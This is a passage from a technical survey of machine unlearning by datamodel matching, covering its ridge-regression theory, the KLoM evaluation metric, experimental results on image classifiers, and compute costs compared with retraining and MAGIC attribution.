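They call this predictor DM-Direct. Using the original model's actual output removes the need to estimate τ₀(x). It also preserves some of the randomness of training, because two original models with different outputs on x get different targets. But both get the same correction, so DM-Direct can shift the distribution of outputs but can't widen or narrow it, as real retraining might.

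Suppose a forget set contains three images, one of which is x, and the original model has a margin of 4.0 on x. The coefficient of x itself is 1.5, a similar image has a coefficient of 0.6, and the third has −0.1, so it slightly lowered the margin. These sum to 2.0, so the target margin is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. Unlearning should lower the probability of the correct class from 0.982 to 0.881 and raise the loss from 0.018 to 0.127, but no further. The actual method uses the same arithmetic with a target for every class score, each with its own datamodel.

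The largest coefficient in a training example's datamodel is usually the one for the example itself. The 2022 fits left this coefficient out, but unlearning requires it because the prediction would otherwise miss the main effect of deleting the example.

Any error in the coefficients becomes an error in the target. For example, if the forget set contains all ten copies of an image, the regression can badly underestimate the effect of removing them. DM-Direct would then set a target near the original output, and the model would keep most of what it had learned from the image.

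DM-Direct can serve as an unlearning method without further training when only corrected predictions are needed, but that is often not enough. The old parameters stay in use and still contain the influence of the forget set, and a privacy request may require deleting them. Computing the correction also requires a separate datamodel for every new input, which slows the system down. A developer who wants to share the model or fine-tune it for another task needs corrected parameters.

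Datamodel Matching (DMM) computes h(x) for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then fine-tunes the model as in oracle matching, with h(x) in place of the oracle's outputs. The targets are computed from the original model and stay fixed during fine-tuning. If they were recomputed from the changing model, each step would subtract the coefficients again.

An early version, *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*, appeared at an ICML workshop in July 2024. It already included both stages, predicting the oracle's outputs and then fine-tuning on them, as well as an analysis of linear regression. The full paper followed in October 2024.

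### Why matching is fast in ridge regression

Missing targets may not be the only reason that oracle matching beats gradient descent. To separate the explanations, Georgiev and colleagues studied ridge regression, where gradient descent on the retain set is certain to reach the right answer. Ridge regression fits a linear model θ by minimising

Σ_i (θᵀx_i − y_i)² + λ‖θ‖².

The penalty λ‖θ‖² discourages large coefficients and ensures that there is exactly one minimum. Georgiev and colleagues drew 100 random points in 400 dimensions, fitted a model θ_full to all of them with λ = 4, and chose five points to forget. Having more dimensions than points imitates a deep network with more parameters than training examples. The goal was to get from θ_full to θ*, the minimum for the 95 retained points. They compared four methods:

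- gradient descent on the ridge objective for the retained points
- the same, combined with gradient ascent on the forgotten points
- oracle matching on all 100 points, with the predictions of θ* as targets
- oracle matching on the retained points only

Oracle matching on all the points converged much faster than gradient descent. Adding gradient ascent gave quick progress at first, but the model then moved away from θ*. Oracle matching on the retained points alone made almost no progress, so most of the speed must come from including the forgotten points with correct targets.

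The explanation is geometric. The retained points span 95 of the 400 dimensions, meaning that adding multiples of them together reaches only those directions. About 24% of the squared length of the forgotten points lies within this span, as one would expect of random points. But less than 0.01% of the required change, θ* − θ_full, lies within it. Comparing the conditions that define the two minima shows why:

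θ_full − θ* = (X_RᵀX_R + λI)⁻¹ X_Fᵀr.

X_R and X_F are matrices whose rows are the retained and forgotten points, and r lists the errors y_i − θ_fullᵀx_i on the forgotten points. Multiplying by the inverse matrix divides components outside the span of the retained points by λ, which is 4, and components inside it by λ plus an eigenvalue of X_RᵀX_R. These eigenvalues average about 400, so the part of the change inside the span is very small. θ_full already fits the retained points, and unlearning should barely change its predictions on them.

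The gradient of the squared error on the retained points always lies in their span, where almost no change is needed. Only the penalty moves the coefficients in other directions, by shrinking them a little at each step. Block and colleagues later used similar geometry to build an unlearning method for neural networks. They look for a parameter change that leaves the outputs on retained examples unchanged to first order, preferring the change that gives the simplest model. This method doesn't need predicted outputs, but the simplest model that fits the retained examples may differ from the one the actual training procedure would produce.

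The first theorem of Georgiev and colleagues gives the exact error after t steps with learning rate η. In a slightly simplified form, with X for the matrix of all 100 points:

gradient descent: θ_t − θ* = (I − 2η(X_RᵀX_R + λI))ᵗ (θ_full − θ*)

oracle matching: θ_t − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ (θ_full − θ*)

Both errors shrink exponentially, but at different rates. Outside the span of the retained points, X_RᵀX_R is zero, so gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. The rate for oracle matching depends on the non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX, which range from roughly 100 to 900 for random data of this size. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate to about 0.001. With that learning rate and λ = 4, gradient descent removes 0.8% of the remaining error per step, while oracle matching removes at least 20%.

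A larger λ speeds up gradient descent, and at λ = 400 it was slightly faster than oracle matching. This exception probably matters little in practice, because λ = 4 gives the best predictions on average for data this noisy, and λ = 400 is a hundred times too strong. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second example, where the data varied much more in some dimensions than in others.

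Neural networks normally train on small random batches, and here oracle matching was faster at both values of λ. The second theorem compares the expected squared distance to θ* with its starting value. If the learning rate is small enough and the points don't all lie on one line, the ratio is

O((1 − γη)ᵗ) for oracle matching, and Ω(1/t²) for gradient descent,

where γ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX divided by the number of points. The error of oracle matching falls at least exponentially, while that of gradient descent can't fall faster than 1/t², up to a constant. (The conference version by Georgiev and colleagues defines γ with the smallest eigenvalue, which is zero when there are more dimensions than points. The bound is useful only with the smallest non-zero one.)

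The difference arises because θ* reproduces every target exactly in oracle matching, so each example's gradient is zero there and random batches don't move the model away. In ridge regression, the gradients of individual examples at θ* cancel only on average, so each random batch pushes the model away. A smaller learning rate reduces these pushes but also slows progress. Even the best fixed learning rate for t steps leaves an error of order 1/t² or more. At λ = 400, the best learning rate for gradient descent on random batches was about 100 times smaller than at λ = 4, which cancelled the benefit of the stronger penalty.

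Both theorems concern linear models and assume that the targets are true oracle outputs, so they don't cover the errors that a datamodel introduces. Those errors could matter a great deal in this example, because a linear model with 400 coefficients can match any 100 targets exactly, including wrong ones. With wrong targets, matching would converge just as quickly to the wrong model, whereas gradient descent on the retain set would still eventually reach θ*.

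## How well the unlearning works and what it costs, 2024 to 2026

Because training is random, testing an unlearning method requires comparing many models it produces with many oracle models. Georgiev and colleagues compared groups of 100, using a measure they call KLoM ("KL divergence of margins").

### Comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 oracle models

KLoM gives a separate score for each input x:

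1. Train 100 oracle models on the retain set.
2. Train 100 models on the full training set and apply the unlearning method to each.
3. Record every model's margin on x, clipping it to lie between −100 and 100.
4. Sort each group's margins into 20 bins and compute

KLoM(x) = Σ_b P_b · log(P_b / Q_b),

where P_b is the share of oracle models whose margin falls in bin b and Q_b is the share of unlearned models. If only one group has margins in a bin, the other group's share there is set to 0.00001 to keep the score finite.

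A score of 0 means that the two histograms are identical. If they don't overlap at all, the score is at most log(100,000), or about 11.5, which Georgiev and colleagues round to 12. Moving the two groups further apart then doesn't change the score.

The score is also asymmetric. If 5 of the 100 oracle models have margins in a bin that no unlearned model reaches, and the groups otherwise agree, the score is about 0.38. If instead 5 unlearned models have margins in a bin that no oracle model reaches, it is only about 0.05. The low score in the second case is a drawback for privacy, because an output that no oracle model would give is a clear sign of imperfect unlearning. The hockey-stick divergence, which Google Research recommends for auditing privacy and unlearning, is closer to the (ε, δ) definition. Georgiev and colleagues chose the KL divergence because it is easier to estimate.

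They give the number of bins but not their edges. Twenty equal bins from −100 to 100 would each be 10 wide, so one bin would hold every margin from 0 to 10, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.5 to 0.99995. KLoM would then miss most of the differences that matter. The bins are probably narrower, because shrinking the datamodel's coefficients by a tenth changed the scores slightly, and such a small shift would rarely show up with bins that wide.

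Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise unlearning evaluations for using average cases and randomly chosen examples. Georgiev and colleagues avoid both problems by also reporting the 95th percentile of KLoM across inputs and by including forget sets of similar images. But a low score can simply mean that there was little to forget, so any unlearning score needs to be compared with the score of a model that has not unlearned anything. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) computed KLoM for such models in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many near-duplicates, the 95th percentile on the forget set was only 0.5 to 2.7.

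### Why a useless classifier can pass U-LiRA

The strongest earlier test was U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from attacks that try to tell whether an example was in a model's training set. The attacker sees an unlearned model's margin on an example and guesses whether the model unlearned that example or never trained on it. The attacker fits one bell curve to the margins of other models that unlearned the example and another to those of models that never trained on it, then picks the curve under which the observed margin is more likely. If unlearning is perfect, the attacker is right half the time.

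An unlearning method that turned every model into a constant function with a margin of 7 on all inputs would count as perfect, because the attacker would guess "unlearned" every time and be right on exactly half the examples. In practice, gradient ascent with too high a learning rate came close to the ideal 50% while validation accuracy fell by 20%. KLoM would penalise both failures, because oracle models don't behave like that.

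KLoM also needs about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA, and doesn't assume that margins follow a bell curve. U-LiRA, however, needs no bins and can judge individual models. A developer couldn't use either to check a real deletion from a large model. KLoM requires 100 retrained (oracle) models per forget set, so the 12 forget sets in the experiments needed 1,200.

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, object to score-based evaluation more generally. They point to attacks that good scores don't rule out:

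- Someone can send deletion requests designed to damage the model.
- Someone who has the parameters from before and after unlearning can reconstruct the deleted data.
- A developer can forge evidence that a model never trained on certain data.

Brimhall and colleagues propose judging unlearning with a game. The attacker gets the original model, the training data, the forget set and both the training and unlearning procedures, then receives a model and must guess whether it came from unlearning or retraining. Unlearning succeeds only if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance. Brimhall and colleagues tested four other unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, and all four failed.

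DMM would probably fail too. Its targets are the original model's outputs minus known corrections, so an attacker with the original model could compute these targets and check whether the new model matches them unusually well. KLoM doesn't detect this link between the two models, because it pools models that started from 100 different originals. But the attacker in this game already has the forget set, so winning doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the deleted data. The standard is also very strict. Brimhall and colleagues proved that a deterministic method can meet it only by producing exactly the retrained model.

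### Results on image classifiers

Georgiev and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a small image network. Three of the nine forget sets were random, with 10, 100 and 500 images (one passage in the paper gives 1,000 for the largest). The other six, with the same range of sizes, contained related images, such as dogs facing a similar way. The researchers picked these images from the extremes of the first two principal components of the datamodel coefficients between training images.

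They also trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 broad classes. One forget set had 500 random images. Each of the other two had 200 images from a single original ImageNet class within one of the broad classes.

Oracle matching, which uses the true oracle outputs as targets, came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Training a new model from scratch needed over 60% of the computation of full retraining to do as well on the forget set. DMM, which uses predicted outputs as targets, came close to oracle matching and clearly beat gradient ascent, gradient descent and SCRUB. These earlier methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

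The comparison gave those methods an advantage in tuning. Georgiev and colleagues tuned each one separately for every forget set, but kept DMM's settings fixed after an initial search, except for the size of the retained sample and the number of passes. Oracle matching also worked over a wider range of learning rates than SCRUB, and once it had unlearned an example, further training rarely undid the result.

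Mavrothalassitis and colleagues confirmed that gradient ascent is unreliable, using KLoM and the same way of choosing forget sets. In most of their runs, with or without added descent on the retain set, the model either barely changed or broke. A few runs on ten random images seemed to succeed, but the researchers found them by trying many settings and picking the best after seeing the scores. They didn't test DMM itself, and their check is not fully independent, because two of them had built an unlearning benchmark with a coauthor of the DMM paper.

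Their explanation is that the forget set and the retain set resemble each other. For a random forget set F, an oracle model's accuracy on F should be close to its accuracy on new data. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most

2 · exp(−2 · |F| · ε²),

where |F| is the number of forgotten examples. For 500 examples and a difference of 10 percentage points, this is about 0.0001. For 10 examples the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing. A CIFAR-10 model that has properly unlearned 500 random images should therefore still classify about 88% of them correctly, and a method that tries to make it fail on them is aiming at the wrong target.

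Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also proved, for a simple form of logistic regression, that ascent can move a model away from the oracle from the first step, in which case stopping early can't help. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples and 100 forgotten ones, and a useful feature appears in 200 of the retained examples and 10 of the forgotten ones. The feature is in 19.1% of all the data but 20% of the retained data, so retraining gives it slightly more weight. Combined descent and ascent gives it less weight, because it subtracts the forget set's average (10%) from the retain set's average (20%), leaving only 10%.

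### What the datamodel has to get right

For a random forget set, most of the effect of deletion on each forgotten image comes from removing that image itself. Using only each image's own coefficient, and ignoring its effect on other images, worked as well as the full datamodel. This simpler method did much worse when the forget set contained related images, especially on the worst-matched ones, and scaling the coefficients up or down didn't fix this. If ten similar dog images are deleted, the model's output on each one is also affected by the removal of the other nine, which the simpler method doesn't account for.

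Oracle matching also needed a large enough sample of retained images, but about 4% of the training set (2,000 images on CIFAR-10) was enough. Larger samples take more compute because every image in the sample needs its own datamodels.

Georgiev and colleagues fitted datamodels using 1,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 trained models. The linear datamodeling score kept rising with more models, but KLoM levelled off. They suggested that this is because the datamodeling score tests predictions for random halves of the training set, while unlearning needs predictions for small, specific deletions. Another possible reason is that the correction can shift the distribution of outputs but not change its spread, so some error remains however good the coefficients are. They concluded that 1,000 models are enough for effective unlearning.

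Georgiev and colleagues report that TRAK needed 1,000 times less computation than regression, and that DMM with TRAK did worse than DMM with regression but still beat all the earlier methods. They used 300 saved models for TRAK and 20,000 trained models for regression. If each of the 300 came from its own training run, TRAK would need only about 67 times less training, so the 1,000-fold figure presumably relies on saving many snapshots from each of a few runs.

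### Reasons for caution

The six related forget sets on CIFAR-10 came from the same kind of datamodels that DMM uses to unlearn them. The test is demanding in one way because these images have large estimated effects on each other. But it leaves out groups whose joint effect a linear datamodel can't capture, such as many copies of one image. The two class-based sets on Living-17 avoid this problem because ImageNet labels define them.

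The accuracy figures are odd. The table shows accuracy in per cent after unlearning four of the CIFAR-10 forget sets. Each method uses the settings that gave it the best 99th-percentile KLoM on the forget set. DM-Direct is the prediction step without fine-tuning.

| Forget set | Oracle | Gradient ascent | Gradient descent | SCRUB | DM-Direct | DMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.48 | 88.34 | 88.44 | 88.29 | 89.97 | 89.90 |
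| 100 related images, first component | 88.51 | 88.07 | 88.48 | 81.99 | 89.93 | 89.86 |
| 500 images, first component | 88.42 | 84.20 | 88.47 | 85.65 | 89.86 | 89.47 |
| 500 images, second component | 88.46 | 10.92 | 88.48 | 85.36 | 89.99 | 89.89 |

Across all nine forget sets, DMM models were 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate than oracle models. A model that perfectly matched the oracle would have the same accuracy, so good unlearning alone can't explain the gap. Fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause, because DM-Direct has the same advantage even when it only corrects for ten random images. More likely, the DMM experiments started from slightly better models or measured accuracy on different images. If the starting models were different, the comparison with the oracle models is slightly biased, though probably against DMM.

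DMM also changed some outputs that it should have left alone. The largest mismatches with oracle models were on retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly reverses the overfitting from the original training. A model is usually more confident on images it has trained on, and fine-tuning it to match targets on a small sample may reduce that confidence on the rest.

Ilyas and his coauthors tested datamodel matching (DMM) only on single deletion requests. A developer could apply DMM repeatedly, but after enough updates the model may have changed so much that the original datamodels no longer describe it.

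### The cost of fitting the datamodels

The under-5% figure covers only the fine-tuning. Georgiev and colleagues leave out the compute needed to fit the datamodels, reasoning that a developer fits them once and can then handle many requests. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues raise "scalability concerns" about DMM when all the compute is counted, but don't give a figure.

The main experiments used 20,000 models, each trained on half the data, which took about as much computation as 10,000 full trainings. If each unlearning request takes 5% of the computation of a full training, DMM saves 95% of a full training per request. It would then take roughly 10,500 requests (10,000 / 0.95) to save as much computation as the initial training used. With 1,000 models, it would take about 530.

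On CIFAR-10, even the smaller number is hard to reach. At 100 images per request, 530 requests would delete 53,000 images, more than the 50,000 in the training set. At ten images per request, they would delete about a tenth of the data, which might be feasible if the datamodels stayed accurate that long. With 20,000 models, the developer would run out of images before breaking even unless the average request covered fewer than five. These estimates assume the developer would otherwise retrain after every request. A developer who could collect requests and retrain once a month would have even less reason to use DMM.

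The initial computation is tolerable for small networks that train in seconds, but 500 full trainings of a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $50 billion. DMM is therefore plausible for large models only if there is a much cheaper way to estimate the coefficients. Georgiev and colleagues note that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much computation as training the original model.

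### More accurate predictions with MAGIC

Because DMM can use any attribution method, better attribution should lead directly to better unlearning. The most striking improvement in accuracy came from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*. Give every training example a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, with 1 for normal training and 0 for removal. The influence of example i on an output f is the derivative ∂f/∂w_i at the normal weights. Earlier methods, including TRAK, only approximate this derivative for deep networks. MAGIC computes it exactly:

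1. Train the model, fixing every random choice, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. Calculate how the output of interest depends on the final parameters.
3. Work backwards through the training steps. At each one, calculate how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output, then how the output depends on the parameters before that step.
4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

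The predicted output after removing a set of examples is f − Σ ∂f/∂w_i, summed over that set. This is the same subtraction that DMM uses, with the derivatives as coefficients. But the prediction is for one particular model rather than the average model, and retraining that model with the same random choices removes the training noise.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also on the right scale, whereas TRAK's were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them before plotting, which may help explain why DMM did worse with TRAK. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data,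 up to 20%, because it relies on a derivative, which describes only small changes well. They tested random removals, so it is unclear how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group of similar examples.

The obstacle is again the amount of computation. MAGIC takes three to five times as much as training the model, which is manageable for one output but has to be repeated for each additional one. To unlearn 100 CIFAR-10 images, DMM needs targets for ten class scores on each of those images and on about 2,000 retained ones. Applying MAGIC to all 21,000 outputs would take as much computation as 63,000 to 105,000 trainings, or six to ten times as much as the regression with 20,000 models. Ilyas and Engstrom mention "near-perfect unlearning" only as something MAGIC might make possible, and list handling many outputs at once as future work.

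MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights have regular effects on the result, but standard training often isn't smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't measure the influence of data from those early steps, so unlearning would leave that influence in the model.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem for language models, which score tens of thousands of possible next tokens at every position in a text. Georgiev and colleagues say that predicting every class score would take too much computation even for all of ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. Researchers have also used a few steps of fine-tuning to restore abilities that language models had supposedly unlearned, so a model can give the right outputs while its parameters still hold what it was meant to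 forget, and KLoM wouldn't detect this. DMM makes only a small change to the original parameters, and Georgiev and colleagues report no test of whether further training brings the forgotten examples back.
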